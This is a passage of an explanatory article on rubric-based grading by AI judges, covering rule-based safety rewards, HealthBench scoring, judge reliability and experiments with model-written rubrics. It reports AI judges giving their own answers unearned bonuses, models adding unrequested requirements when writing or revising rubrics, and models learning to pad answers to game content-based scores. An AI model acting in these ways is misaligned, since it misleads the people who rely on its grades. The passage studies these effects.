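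Mu and colleagues didn't test equal weights. Dawes found that equal weights often predict as well as fitted ones, but his sums only had to put cases in the right order. Here the sum also has to be large enough to compete with the helpfulness reward.

### When equal weights are not equal

Equal weights don't give criteria equal influence if the judge's answers are probabilities or other graded scores, as Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*. Suppose the judge gives "contains an apology" an average score of 0.95 when it is true and 0.05 when it is false, but gives "is judgmental" averages of 0.6 and 0.3. The gap is 0.9 for the apology and 0.3 for judgmental tone, so with equal weights the apology moves the total score three times as much. In general, a criterion's influence is its weight times this gap.

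Rescaling every criterion to the same gap, the obvious fix, made rankings worse in most of their tests. Dividing by a small gap also magnifies the judge's errors on the criteria where its judgments are least certain.

Fan and colleagues also compared equal weights with the weights supplied by a benchmark and with weights that a small network learned from labeled examples, using a method based on Mu and colleagues'. These are the percentages of groups of answers that came out in exactly the right order, with the open model Qwen3.6 27B as the judge:

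| Form of the judge's answers | Equal weights | Benchmark's weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 56.8 | 58.5 | 62.0 |
| Probability of yes | 81.4 | 80.4 | 82.0 |

Learned weights did better than equal weights in nine of ten settings, usually by less than two points. Using probabilities instead of yes/no answers helped far more, partly because yes/no counts often produce ties, which this measure treats as errors.

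The benchmark's weights did worse than equal weights in four of the ten settings. This doesn't show that importance is irrelevant, because Fan and colleagues defined the correct order by how many criteria each answer truly met, which makes equal weights correct by definition. Learned weights can help here only by compensating for the judge's errors.

In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) try to stop minor criteria from together outweighing an essential one, as they could in the refund example. In the paper's own example, an answer that names the wrong capital of France scores higher than the correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. Overlapping criteria cause a similar problem by giving an answer credit several times for the same thing.

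Their method needs no labeled examples. A model compares two criteria at a time and picks the more important one for the question, seeing each pair in both orders to cancel out position bias. If it picks the same criterion both times, that criterion should weigh $\alpha$ times as much as the other. Otherwise, the two should weigh the same. A standard calculation (the principal eigenvector of the table of these ratios) finds the weights that best fit the comparisons. With $\alpha = 3$, the correct city would get 0.6 and the heading and closing 0.2 each, so the right answer would win by 0.6 to 0.4.

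Yang and colleagues report that this weighting method beat equal weights on six benchmarks of human and other preference labels. A reader can also check each comparison and the model's brief reason for it. But ten criteria require 90 comparisons, and the quality of the weights depends on how well the model judges the criteria's relative importance.

### SCALES and the price of a fitted formula

SCALES, mentioned earlier for its "error buffer" argument, uses a set of decision trees instead of a weighted sum. In *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*, Nguyen and Ghose (2026) had four judges answer CheckEval-style checklists of 16 to 24 questions about SummEval's summaries, then trained the trees to predict the average human rating from the yes/no answers. Unlike a weighted sum, trees can let the effect of one answer depend on the others. For example, a "no" on grammar might matter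 much more in a summary that is already confusing than in one that is otherwise clear.

Average agreement between judges, where 1 means identical scores, rose from 0.84 with a holistic prompt to 0.96. Some of this gain is automatic, since the trees were trained to predict the same human rating whichever judge had answered. But agreement was also high when the trees were trained without one judge's answers.

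SCALES also came closer to the human ratings than the holistic prompt on all four qualities. On coherence, the plain share of yeses was further from the ratings than the holistic score was. The trees may have done better partly because they had learned how high SummEval's raters usually score, which the other two methods had no chance to learn.

The drawback of using trees is that nobody can redo the calculation by hand. In the refusal example, anyone can see that the judgmental tone lowered Reply B's score by 2.4 points. A set of trees has no single weight for each question, so SCALES uses SHAP, a method that takes the difference between a score and the average score and assigns each question a share of it. Developers can use the resulting list of questions, ranked by influence, to decide what to examine. The ranking reflects how the trees used the judge's answers, but those answers may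 be wrong, and a question's influence may come from a quirk of the training data.

Even OpenAI's linear formula is less transparent than it looks in the example. The class probabilities come from statements that also have their own weights, so a judgmental tone affects the reward through several inputs. The total also includes the helpfulness reward, a number with no explanation, so a reader can trace only the rule-based part.

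The two methods also depend on labeled data in different ways. Mu and colleagues derive their rankings from the written policy, so a new policy requires new synthetic examples and a quick refit rather than months of human labeling. But the same judge helped check that the examples had the intended flaws. If it consistently misjudges a statement, the fitted weights may incorporate the error instead of correcting it. A new helpfulness model would also require a refit, because the weights have to balance its scores.

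SCALES needs human ratings, and Nguyen and Ghose used half of SummEval's summaries to train the trees. Few developers have that many ratings for a new product. The trees also learn whatever preferences the raters had. SCALES has so far been tested only on news summaries, so it is unclear whether a fitted formula would work on other kinds of text without new ratings.

### Rule-based rewards at OpenAI since 2024

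OpenAI used a forerunner of this method to train GPT-4. It had GPT-4 sort replies using a multiple-choice rubric, with options such as a refusal in the desired style, and used the result as an extra reward. OpenAI reports in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it has used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and plans to use them in later models.

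Its published methods then moved in another direction. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching reasoning models the text of the safety policy so that they can think about it before answering. For GPT-5, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, replaced the choice between refusing and complying with a reward for being as helpful as the policy allows. One model scores the answer's safety $s$ from 0 to 1, another scores its helpfulness $h$ from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

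$$r = h \cdot s$$

Because the two scores are multiplied, an answer with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. Mu and colleagues add their scores, so helpfulness can make up for harm unless the penalty is large enough. Multiplying also needs no fitted weights, but it uses two broad scores instead of a list of narrow statements, so it is harder to see why an answer lost points.

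OpenAI's idea of a good refusal also changed. Under the 2024 rules, a hard refusal lost points if it contained anything beyond an apology and a "no". Yuan and colleagues reward refusals that give a reason and offer safe alternatives, so the replies OpenAI now prefers would lose points under the old rules.

In a controlled comparison, human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for a model trained to refuse. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The refusal-trained model learned from whether it had refused correctly, so this comparison doesn't show how the new method would compare with a weighted list of statements.

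OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model's safety measures as similar to those of earlier models in the series. Yuan and colleagues discuss rule-based rewards only as related work. It is unclear whether OpenAI still uses them in any part of its training.

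## Grading medical advice against doctors' criteria: HealthBench

OpenAI's rule-based rewards use the same 21 statements for every refusal, but what good medical advice has to contain depends on the patient. For HealthBench, a benchmark that Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in May 2025, physicians therefore wrote separate criteria for each conversation. The benchmark has 5,000 conversations in which a chatbot talks with a member of the public or a health professional, and the model under test writes the next reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 physicians from 60 countries contributed, and the conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. The physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria, or nearly ten per conversation.

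Exam questions, the older way to test medical models, measure something different from HealthBench. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) introduces a medical model and compares it with others. In that comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the top score on a set of difficult exam questions, at 71%, but scored only 23% on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 conversations that are difficult for leading models.

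### Points and penalties

Each criterion is worth up to 10 points, positive for something a good reply should do and negative for a mistake. The judge (GPT-4.1 in the original version) reads the conversation, the reply and a criterion, and marks it as met or not met. It doesn't see the point values.

The score for conversation $j$ is the points earned divided by the positive points available:

$$s_j = \frac{\sum_i w_i a_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

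As before, $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $a_i$ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a user writes that one side of her father's mouth is drooping and his speech is slurred, and asks whether he should lie down and wait. These are signs of a stroke. A short list of criteria might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | +10 | yes |
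| Tells her to note when the symptoms began | +5 | yes |
| Tells her not to give him food or drink | +5 | no |
| Recommends giving him aspirin | −8 | yes |

Aspirin is dangerous if the stroke is due to bleeding, so meeting the last criterion loses the reply points. The reply scores (10 + 5 − 8) / 20, or 0.35.

A reply that meets both of the +5 criteria and doesn't recommend aspirin, but never mentions an ambulance, scores 10/20, or 0.50. A reply that says only "call an ambulance now" gets the same score, although it is far more useful. Every weighted sum has this weakness, which is called compensation. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, avoids a purely additive score by requiring answers to reach a threshold of coverage.

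A reply that only recommends aspirin scores −0.40. TechRound and others describe each conversation's score as lying between 0 and 1, but *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts the benchmark for Japan, explains that HealthBench doesn't clip individual scores. The limits apply to the average over all $m$ conversations:

$$S = \min\left(1,\; \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j\right)\right)$$

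If a model scores −0.40 on one conversation and 1.00 on another, its average is 0.30. Clipping negative scores to zero before averaging would raise the average to 0.50 and hide part of the harm.

Physicians also assigned the criteria to five qualities: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following, so readers can see where a model loses points. In the KMed comparison, the open model Gemma 4 31B scored 23 out of 100 on HealthBench Hard. It scored 73 on communication quality but only 9 on context awareness, which includes noticing that important details are missing. A reader might easily have given its fluent replies a higher overall grade.

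### Checking the judge against physicians

To test the judge, OpenAI asked physicians to mark replies too, using 34 general "consensus criteria" instead of the thousands written for single conversations. A consensus criterion applies to a conversation only if most of the physicians who considered it agreed that it was relevant. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes these criteria as measures of whether the reply makes the right decision for this user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text. A smaller version of the benchmark, HealthBench Consensus, scores 3,671 conversations on these criteria alone.

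Physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion, even when they agree that the criterion is the right one to use. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 marks that 186 physicians gave to 29,511 combinations of a conversation, a reply and a criterion. Usually two physicians marked each combination, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

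GPT-4.1's marks had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' marks. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". It is stricter than accuracy here because physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would be 77% accurate but have a macro F1 of only 0.44. OpenAI reported that agreement ranged from 55% to 75% both between two physicians and between a physician and the judge, so by this test GPT-4.1 is about as reliable as a second physician.

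Results for other judges are mixed. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a method for building medical models, reports that Gemma 4 31B scored 0.698 as a judge on OpenAI's data, while physicians scored 0.672 against each other. In *JHealthBench-L*, judges scored only 0.667 to 0.674 on 52 of the English conversations, while the physicians scored 0.728 against each other.

These tests on OpenAI's data all use the consensus criteria, so they don't measure how well a judge marks the other 48,500 or so criteria. The Japanese study gives some idea of how hard that is for people. Two physicians marked about a dozen criteria for each of 78 replies. They agreed on 75.6% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.51, and their scores for the same reply differed by 0.235 on average. A score for a single conversation is therefore very imprecise, although random differences like these mostly cancel out over thousands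 of conversations.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that most of the variation in physicians' marks, about 82%, depended on the particular case. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and differences between physicians, such as some being stricter than others, explained only 2.4%. Physicians were much more likely to disagree when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked important information, but real medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer conversations could therefore reduce disagreement, though probably not by much, since missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

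Systematic differences between judges don't cancel out. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 6.9 points higher on HealthBench than OpenAI had reported and 11.6 points higher on HealthBench Hard, but 6.4 points lower on HealthBench Consensus. The settings for generating the replies may explain some of these differences. Still, two judges can match physicians about equally well and give quite different totals, because one may wrongly mark criteria as met where the other wrongly marks them as unmet. *MeditronFO* therefore compares models only under the same judge.

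### HealthBench Professional and the length penalty

OpenAI released a harder benchmark, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026 (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026). It covers the work that clinicians bring to a chatbot: consultations about patients, writing and medical research. At least three physicians reviewed each example. In about a third, physicians deliberately tried to make the model fail. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists both benchmarks among the tests the company uses to measure progress in ChatGPT's health answers.

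The scoring still relies on positive and negative points, but GPT-5.4 is now the judge and long answers lose points. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a summary of the paper, the deduction is 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters above 2,000. For an answer of $L$ characters, where $L$ is more than 2,000, the adjusted score is

$$s_{\text{adj}} = s - 1.47 \times \frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

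A 5,000-character answer loses 8.8 points. *InclusionMed* (2026), which tests models on several medical benchmarks, notes that points are deducted before the scores are averaged, and that only the final average is clipped.

The penalty is necessary because the criteria reward what a reply contains and mostly don't account for the effort of reading it. An extra paragraph may meet another positive criterion, and it loses points only if it also meets a negative one, which seems to be uncommon. *Cura 1T* (2026), a report on another medical model, found that its starting model lost points on HealthBench mainly by leaving out required content, and much less by meeting negative criteria. Adding advice therefore tends to raise the score even if most of it is useless to the patient, and a model trained on such a score can learn to always add more.

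Physicians could add a criterion such as "Is the reply concise?", and the consensus criterion about buried referrals already covers part of the problem. But a yes/no criterion can deduct points only once, however long the reply is. A penalty that grows with length has to come from a character count, not from the judge's answers.

Even so, the penalty is fairly mild. In the stroke example, a +5 criterion is worth a quarter of the available points, or 25 out of 100. Adding 500 characters to a reply already over the limit would raise its score on average if they had more than a 6% chance of meeting that criterion (1.47/25). The penalty limits long digressions, but there is still a reason to add anything a physician might plausibly have listed.

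*MDIA* (2026), which describes a medical system made of several AI agents, criticizes the length correction for penalizing text that is useful in medicine, such as references that let a doctor check the advice. The paper suggests leaving references and appendices out of the count, asking clinicians to validate the relationship between length and quality, and testing whether the penalty should be linear.

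Adjusting scores for length can change which model comes first. KMed-31B's developers reported that it had the highest raw score in their comparison on HealthBench Hard, at 51.5, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 42.3, but they acknowledge that the adjustment changes the order of the models.

Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*, a leaderboard, lists these results from the first months:

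| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| MDIA | 62.7 |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |

The physicians were specialists in the relevant field and had web access and unlimited time. Later scores are higher but not comparable. In the KMed report of November 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 69.2 and KMed-31B scored 59.2, but that evaluation used GPT-5 mini as the judge and did not deduct points for length. *Cura 1T* reports 66.2 for its own model.

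### When the judge marks its own answers

In the early results, an OpenAI model judged other OpenAI models on OpenAI's benchmark. *MDIA* raises this as a concern because the company has published only total scores for HealthBench Professional, without the individual answers or the judge's marks. Outsiders therefore lose one of the main advantages of this kind of grading, which is being able to trace the totals back to the criteria.

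Pombal and colleagues, whose work on software tests showed strong self-preference, also measured it on HealthBench. Here no program can determine the right answer, so they used the majority vote of five large judges from different model families as the reference. They calculated how far each judge's scores differed from the reference, then subtracted the judge's average difference across all models, so that a judge that was lenient with everyone would not seem biased. These are the bonuses that seven of the 12 judges gave themselves, in points out of 100:

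| Judge | Bonus to itself |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +10.9 |
| GPT-5 | +4.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1.5 |
| Qwen 3 235B | +0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −2.1 |

Self-preference is not universal with yes/no criteria, but it can be large enough to change a ranking. GPT-5 underrated Gemma 3 27B by 2.6 points and overrated itself, so using it as the judge widened the gap between the two models by 7.3 points. It also overrated Claude Sonnet 4.5, by 2.0 points, so its unearned advantage over that model was only 2.6 points. But it underrated OpenAI's other model, gpt-oss-120b, by 1.5 points.

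The reference is imperfect because the majority could be wrong where GPT-5 is right. It also includes a judge from every model family under test, and Pombal and colleagues say this makes the bias look smaller than it is.

The bias was worse for negative criteria, where judges more often overlooked mistakes in their own replies. It was also worse for criteria about communication, global health and emergency referrals than for criteria about accuracy.

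In the first HealthBench Professional results, GPT-5.4 scored 4.4 points higher than the physicians, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. On the older benchmark, GPT-5 raised its own score by about the same amount when it was the judge, so a similar bias could account for GPT-5.4's whole lead. It could not plausibly account for ChatGPT for Clinicians' lead of more than 15 points.

Broad criteria leave models even more room to favor their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 real questions from US physicians. Each model then scored all eight answers from 0 to 5 on five qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, and ranked them. The judges saw the answers in random order, without the models' names. All eight favored their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. The bias remained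 when the judges ranked answers to 100 of the questions without any criteria. Showing them which model had written each answer weakened the bias slightly, so open favoritism toward a known name is unlikely to explain it.

Ansari and colleagues' judges saw all the answers side by side, which Pombal and colleagues had found makes self-preference worse. The judges' rankings also didn't have to follow their own scores. The study therefore can't show whether yes/no criteria would have reduced the bias on these questions. Both groups recommend using judges from several model families. Pombal and colleagues also found, on simple writing instructions, that dropping the criteria on which judges often disagreed reduced self-preference. Doing this on HealthBench would be risky because it could remove difficult but important questions about care.

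### Predicting the marks without reading the reply

A judge's marks could also depend very little on the reply. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested for this on HealthBench. The researchers had Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, mark replies from four other small models. They then trained a separate program to predict the marks from the text of the criterion, without the conversation or the reply.

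The method's balanced accuracy on new criteria was between 0.80 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. Criteria marked "not met" tended to be longer and more often contained words such as "not" and "fails". The method also worked on ResearchRubrics, a benchmark outside medicine.

Even a perfect judge would produce some of this pattern, because it is often possible to guess whether a reply meets a criterion without reading the reply. Criteria that demand several specific details are hard to meet, and negative criteria describe mistakes that most replies avoid. The program also learned from one model's replies at a time, so it could pick up what that model usually leaves out.

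Bagaria and colleagues recognized this problem and ran a more direct test. For each of 493 criteria, another model wrote one reply meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge marked both replies correctly in only 37.7% of the pairs, gave both the same mark in 44.4%, and marked both incorrectly in 17.8%. Overall, it marked the criterion as met for 59% of the replies meant to meet it and 40% of those meant to violate it.

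The effect on a ranking follows from those two rates. If $t$ is the share of criteria that a model's replies really meet, the share that the judge marks as met is

$$0.40 + (0.59 - 0.40)\,t$$

A model that truly meets 10 percentage points more of the criteria than its rival would appear to lead by only about 2 points. Unlike self-preference, which favors a particular model, errors of this kind bring all the models' scores closer together, so small biases and random noise can more easily change the ranking.

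These rates probably exaggerate the problem for stronger judges. Bagaria and colleagues argue that the cause isn't a lack of capability, but they tested only one judge, with 7 billion parameters. The model that wrote the paired replies was also small, and its replies may not always have met or violated the criterion as intended, although the researchers checked the pairs by hand.

Another test reversed the criterion and left the reply unchanged. The mark changed as expected for only 16.8% of the replies from one model and 32.2% of those from another. This is weaker evidence against the judge, because a reply can fail both versions of a criterion. If a reply never mentions an ambulance, "not met" is the right mark for both "tells the user to call an ambulance" and "tells the user not to call an ambulance". Most of the unchanged marks were "not met" both times.

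## How the questions set the strictness: grading cloud security reports

When an automated grader seems too harsh or too lenient, people usually try a better judge or a stricter prompt. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Saeid Asgari and colleagues at Microsoft tested whether the judge is the cause. They varied one factor at a time: the questions, their number, their presentation, the scoring rule and the judge.

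In Asgari and colleagues' scenario, an AI agent inspects a company's cloud system and reports its security weaknesses. They invented 12 cloud systems. The judge sees an inventory of each one, with two weaknesses that a correct report must mention and several minor points that it may leave out.

In one system, anyone on the internet can read a folder of payroll files, and logging is off on the same storage account, so nobody could tell who had read them. Another folder is public on purpose because it only holds parts of a website. A correct report names the exposed payroll files and the disabled logging. Each flawed report has a single fault: it leaves out the logging problem, invents another exposed folder, puts the payroll files in the wrong account, or claims without evidence that an attacker could use them to break into other systems. The first set has 24 correct and 48 flawed reports.

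One of the researchers wrote six yes/no questions for each system, such as whether the report says that logging is off. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote another twelve from the inventory alone. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the judge, and a report had to get a "yes" on every question to pass. These are the shares of correct reports that passed, with the same questions presented in three ways:

| Questions | Yes/no checklist | One paragraph, one verdict | Each scored 1 to 5, pass at 4 |
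|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 95.8% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Written by Opus | 4.2% | 4.2% | 8.3% |

Every flawed report failed in all six cases. Changing the judge to Claude Haiku 5.5 or Opus 5.5 made little difference. On the checklists, 95.8% to 100% of correct reports passed with the hand-written questions, compared with 0% to 4.2% with the questions Opus wrote.

Opus's questions were so strict because they included requirements that weren't in the task. A correct report only had to name the two weaknesses. One question was whether the report also recommends closing the payroll folder to the public, and another was whether it mentions a minor point, that the accounts lack resource locks.

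The comparison is a little unfair to Opus. The researchers decided what counted as a correct report and wrote the hand-made questions, while Opus had to guess their standard from the inventory. A human consultant might also have expected the reports to include advice on fixing the problems. Requiring exactly twelve questions may have encouraged padding, but only 20.8% of correct reports passed even with just the four questions Opus ranked most important. The experiment is strong evidence that strictness depends on what the questions require, but weaker evidence that models write bad questions.

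There is better evidence for the second point from other model families. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, had seven judges choose the better of two answers in 1,147 pairs, using criteria written by either the judge or human experts. Human criteria raised every judge's accuracy by 22 to 28 points, with GPT-5.1 going from 54.6% to 82.9%. In one case, a user asked for a program that converts every possible database query into another format, which isn't realistic. The human criteria favored the answer that said so. The model's criteria required specific software libraries the user hadn't asked for, and the judge preferred an answer that falsely claimed to handle everything. Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, many with a worse answer that looks more polished, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary answers.

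### Grading without questions

Asgari and colleagues also had the judges simply decide whether each report was correct. Every judge passed every correct report, but Sonnet also passed all the reports with a missing finding, Haiku passed 83% of them, and Opus passed 75%. The prompt included no instruction to look for omissions.

The judges differed most when the standard was vague. They rated each report from 1 to 5 on three broad qualities, and a report needed a 5 on each to pass. Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%.

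Adding questions to a rubric can catch more flawed reports without making the rubric too strict. Sonnet caught 52% of the flawed reports with two of the hand-written questions, 74% with four, and 100% with all six. The share of correct reports that passed stayed at 95.8%.

### How small errors add up

Under the all-must-pass rule, each question is another chance for a false fail. Let $f_i$ be the probability that a correct output gets a "no" on question $i$. If the errors are independent, the probability that a correct output passes all $k$ questions is

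$$P(\text{pass}) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} (1 - f_i)$$

With ten questions that each wrongly fail 5% of correct outputs, the product is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A person checking the questions one by one would probably find nothing wrong, since each is right 95% of the time. A question that demands something no correct report contains has an $f_i$ of 1, which makes the product zero. When Asgari and colleagues calculated this product for 12 versions of their rubrics, it was within two points of the actual pass rate.

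Some benchmarks apply the rule to much longer lists. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey in which a sample task, a memo about a corporate takeover, has 57 criteria and no partial credit. If the judge wrongly failed each criterion 1% of the time, and its errors were independent, 44% of perfect memos would fail. For 95% of them to pass, the error rate would have to be below 0.1% per criterion. Real errors tend to occur together, so fewer perfect memos would fail than these figures suggest.

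Artificial Analysis runs Harvey's benchmark on 120 private tasks. Its main score is the share of tasks with every criterion met, to reflect the standard of professional legal work. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for AI agents, is even stricter, because a task doesn't pass if the judge finds a single criterion ambiguous. Such rules are understandable, since a takeover memo that misses one important clause could be worse than no memo. But a low score may come from the judge's mistakes as well as the model's, and the score alone doesn't show which.

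### Allowing one "no"

Opus also wrote a second rubric, with four to ten questions per system. Asgari and colleagues used it on a larger set of 36 correct and 72 flawed reports. Only two of the correct reports (5.6%) passed. When they applied the "at most one no" rule to the same answers, 25 passed (69.4%), so nearly two thirds of the correct reports had failed because of a single "no". The correct report on the payroll files would still fail, since it got three "no" answers.

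Asgari and colleagues don't say how many flawed reports would also pass under the looser rule. With a good rubric, the number could be large. In the payroll system, the reports with the missing finding, the invented folder and the exaggerated attack each got one "no" on the hand-written rubric. All three would pass if one "no" were allowed, and only the report with the wrong account, which got four, would still fail. Precise questions that don't overlap make a rubric easy to understand, but a given flaw then often produces only one "no".

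Other changes to the formula seem to matter much less. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's answers fixed and compared several ways of weighting and grouping the criteria. None brought a consistent improvement. But all the formulas were kinds of weighted average, so a single "no" could not reject the output.

### Does the judge matter after all?

All three of Asgari and colleagues' judges are Claude models, which may read a question in similar ways because they come from the same developer. The reports are only a few sentences long, and the inventories are short. The samples are also small. Each correct report in the first set is worth 4.2 percentage points, though that hardly matters for a difference between 96% and 4%.

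Judges differ more on longer material. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 judges with human labels on 2,458 criteria. Some criteria applied to research reports averaging about 7,000 tokens, and the rest applied to records of AI agents writing software, averaging about 49,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest balanced accuracy on the research reports, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 had the highest on the software records, at 89.4%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 51.6% on the reports, close to chance, and 61.7% on the software records.

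The best judges also made different mistakes. On the software records, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. A judge can therefore add requirements that aren't in the question. If a judge were right 89.4% of the time on criteria that an output meets, and its errors were independent, only about a third of perfect outputs would pass all ten criteria in a set of ten.

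So the judge has little influence when the questions are clear and the material is short, but probably much more when it has to search a long record for the answer. Weak judges may not follow the questions at all, as Bagaria and colleagues found with a small model on HealthBench.

### Answers that people had accepted

The security reports are synthetic, and Asgari and colleagues decided which were correct. They therefore repeated the experiment on RAGTruth, a collection of AI-written answers and summaries in which people have marked statements that the source doesn't support. They used 80 faithful responses and 80 with at least one unsupported statement. Opus wrote ten general questions and ranked them by importance, and Sonnet was the judge.

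| Method | Faithful responses passed | Unfaithful responses caught |
|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict, no questions | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| Top 3 questions | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| Top 6 questions | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| All 10 questions | 41.2% | 95.0% |

Using three questions seems reasonable here, since they caught four more percentage points of the unfaithful responses and wrongly rejected three more points of the faithful ones. Adding the other seven questions wrongly rejected another 36 points of the faithful responses and caught almost no additional unfaithful ones.

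According to one source, Oracle's founder stepped down as chief executive and two people replaced him. Asked why Oracle has two chief executives, a model answered that this was because its founder had stepped down. The human annotators accepted this answer, but the judge answered "no" to two of the ten questions, one about inferences that go beyond the source and one about unsupported answers. The inference question by itself failed more than half of the 40 faithful answers of this type, because answering a question from several passages usually requires some inference.

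When Sonnet read the same ten questions as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, 75% of the faithful responses passed. Presenting the questions this way had made no real difference for the security reports, where Opus's questions required content that was plainly missing. Here the violations were borderline, and a judge giving an overall verdict could decide that a slight inference didn't matter, which the all-must-pass rule doesn't allow.

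The effect was smaller on SummEdits, a set of conversation summaries with human labels. With ten questions instead of an overall verdict, 76.7% of consistent summaries passed, down from 91.1%, and 83.6% of inconsistent ones were caught, up from 76.0%.

### Why a test set can hide false fails

A rubric that fails nearly everything should be easy to spot, but the usual way of testing judges can make it look good. Developers often build a test set by planting faults in outputs, so most of the set is flawed. If a share $q$ of the set is flawed, the rubric catches a share $c$ of the flawed outputs, and a share $p$ of the correct ones pass, then

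$$\text{Accuracy} = q\,c + (1-q)\,p$$

On the larger set of security reports, Opus's second rubric caught 98.6% of the flawed reports and passed 5.6% of the correct ones. The hand-written rubric caught 83.3% and passed 97.2%. Their accuracy depends on the mix:

| Rubric | 90% of the set flawed | 50% flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by Opus | 89% | 52% |
| Written by hand | 85% | 90% |

On the mostly flawed set, the nearly useless rubric scores higher, and rejecting every report without reading it would score higher still, at 90%. Asgari and colleagues recommend reporting $c$ and $p$ separately, or at least their average.

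The hand-written rubric caught only 83.3% here because the larger set includes 12 unplanned misses, all of which it passed. These reports omit a real weakness that the rubric's writer didn't know about.

### Sharing credit and blame

Because the judge answers each question separately, anyone can work out from the recorded answers what a rubric with fewer questions would have decided, without running the judge again. Asgari and colleagues use this to measure what each question contributes, using the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's joint result among its members.

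Imagine adding the questions to an empty rubric in random order. An output passes until the first question with a "no" arrives, and that question causes the failure. If $n$ questions have a "no", each is equally likely to arrive first, so each one's share of the failure is

$$\phi = \frac{1}{n}$$

Questions answered "yes" get no share. A share counts as credit for catching the flaw if the output was flawed, and as blame for a false fail if it was correct.

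In an example from the paper, a rubric has four questions, A to D, and the judge has graded five outputs:

| Output | Really flawed? | Questions with a "no" | Share for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | A | 1 |
| 2 | yes | A, B | 1/2 |
| 3 | yes | B, C, D | 1/3 |
| 4 | no | D | 1 (blame) |
| 5 | no | none | none |

A has a credit of 1.5, B has 0.83, and C and D have 0.33 each. The credits add up to 3, the number of flawed outputs caught. D has all of the blame. Counting how often each question got a "no" would be misleading, because A, B and D all have two. Removing A would let the first output pass, whereas removing D would let the correct fourth output pass and the rubric would still catch all three flawed ones.

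These values change when the rubric does, so they need recalculating after every edit. Deleting B or C alone would lose no catches, but if both were deleted, only D would catch the third output. A question with no credit may still be useful, since the test outputs might not include the flaw it is meant to catch.

Calculating a Shapley value generally means considering every subset of the questions, which is over a thousand for ten questions. Under the all-must-pass rule, going through the answers once is enough. Besides those answers, the method needs only a correct pass/fail label for each output. On the larger set of security reports, the hand-written questions had a total blame of 1, from one false fail, and Opus's second rubric had a total blame of 34.

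### When a model revises its own rubric

Developers often ask a model to look over a rubric for gaps and ambiguities. Asgari and colleagues had Claude models do this for four rounds, starting from the hand-written questions. These are the shares of correct reports that passed:

| Reviser | Before | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, first run | 97.2% | 5.6% |
| Opus, second run | 97.2% | 11.1% |
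| Haiku | 97.2% | 5.6% |
| Sonnet | 97.2% | 63.9% |
| Opus, same number of questions | 97.2% | 72.2% |
| Opus, only deleting or merging | 97.2% | 100% |

Most of the damage came from new requirements to give advice on fixing the problems. In the payroll system, Opus's final version had nine questions, and every correct report failed three of them. Those three required reports to recommend closing the folder, mention missing logs on a second account, and mention at least one minor setting. An expert might well want all of this in a report, which is probably why the revisions looked like improvements.

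Revision could also make a rubric too lenient. Asgari and colleagues had given 36 labeled reports and the judge's answers to Opus and had it correct its second rubric once. The share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to over 80%. Opus also added a question about whether the report covers every other real weakness in the inventory, and with it the judge caught all 12 unplanned misses.

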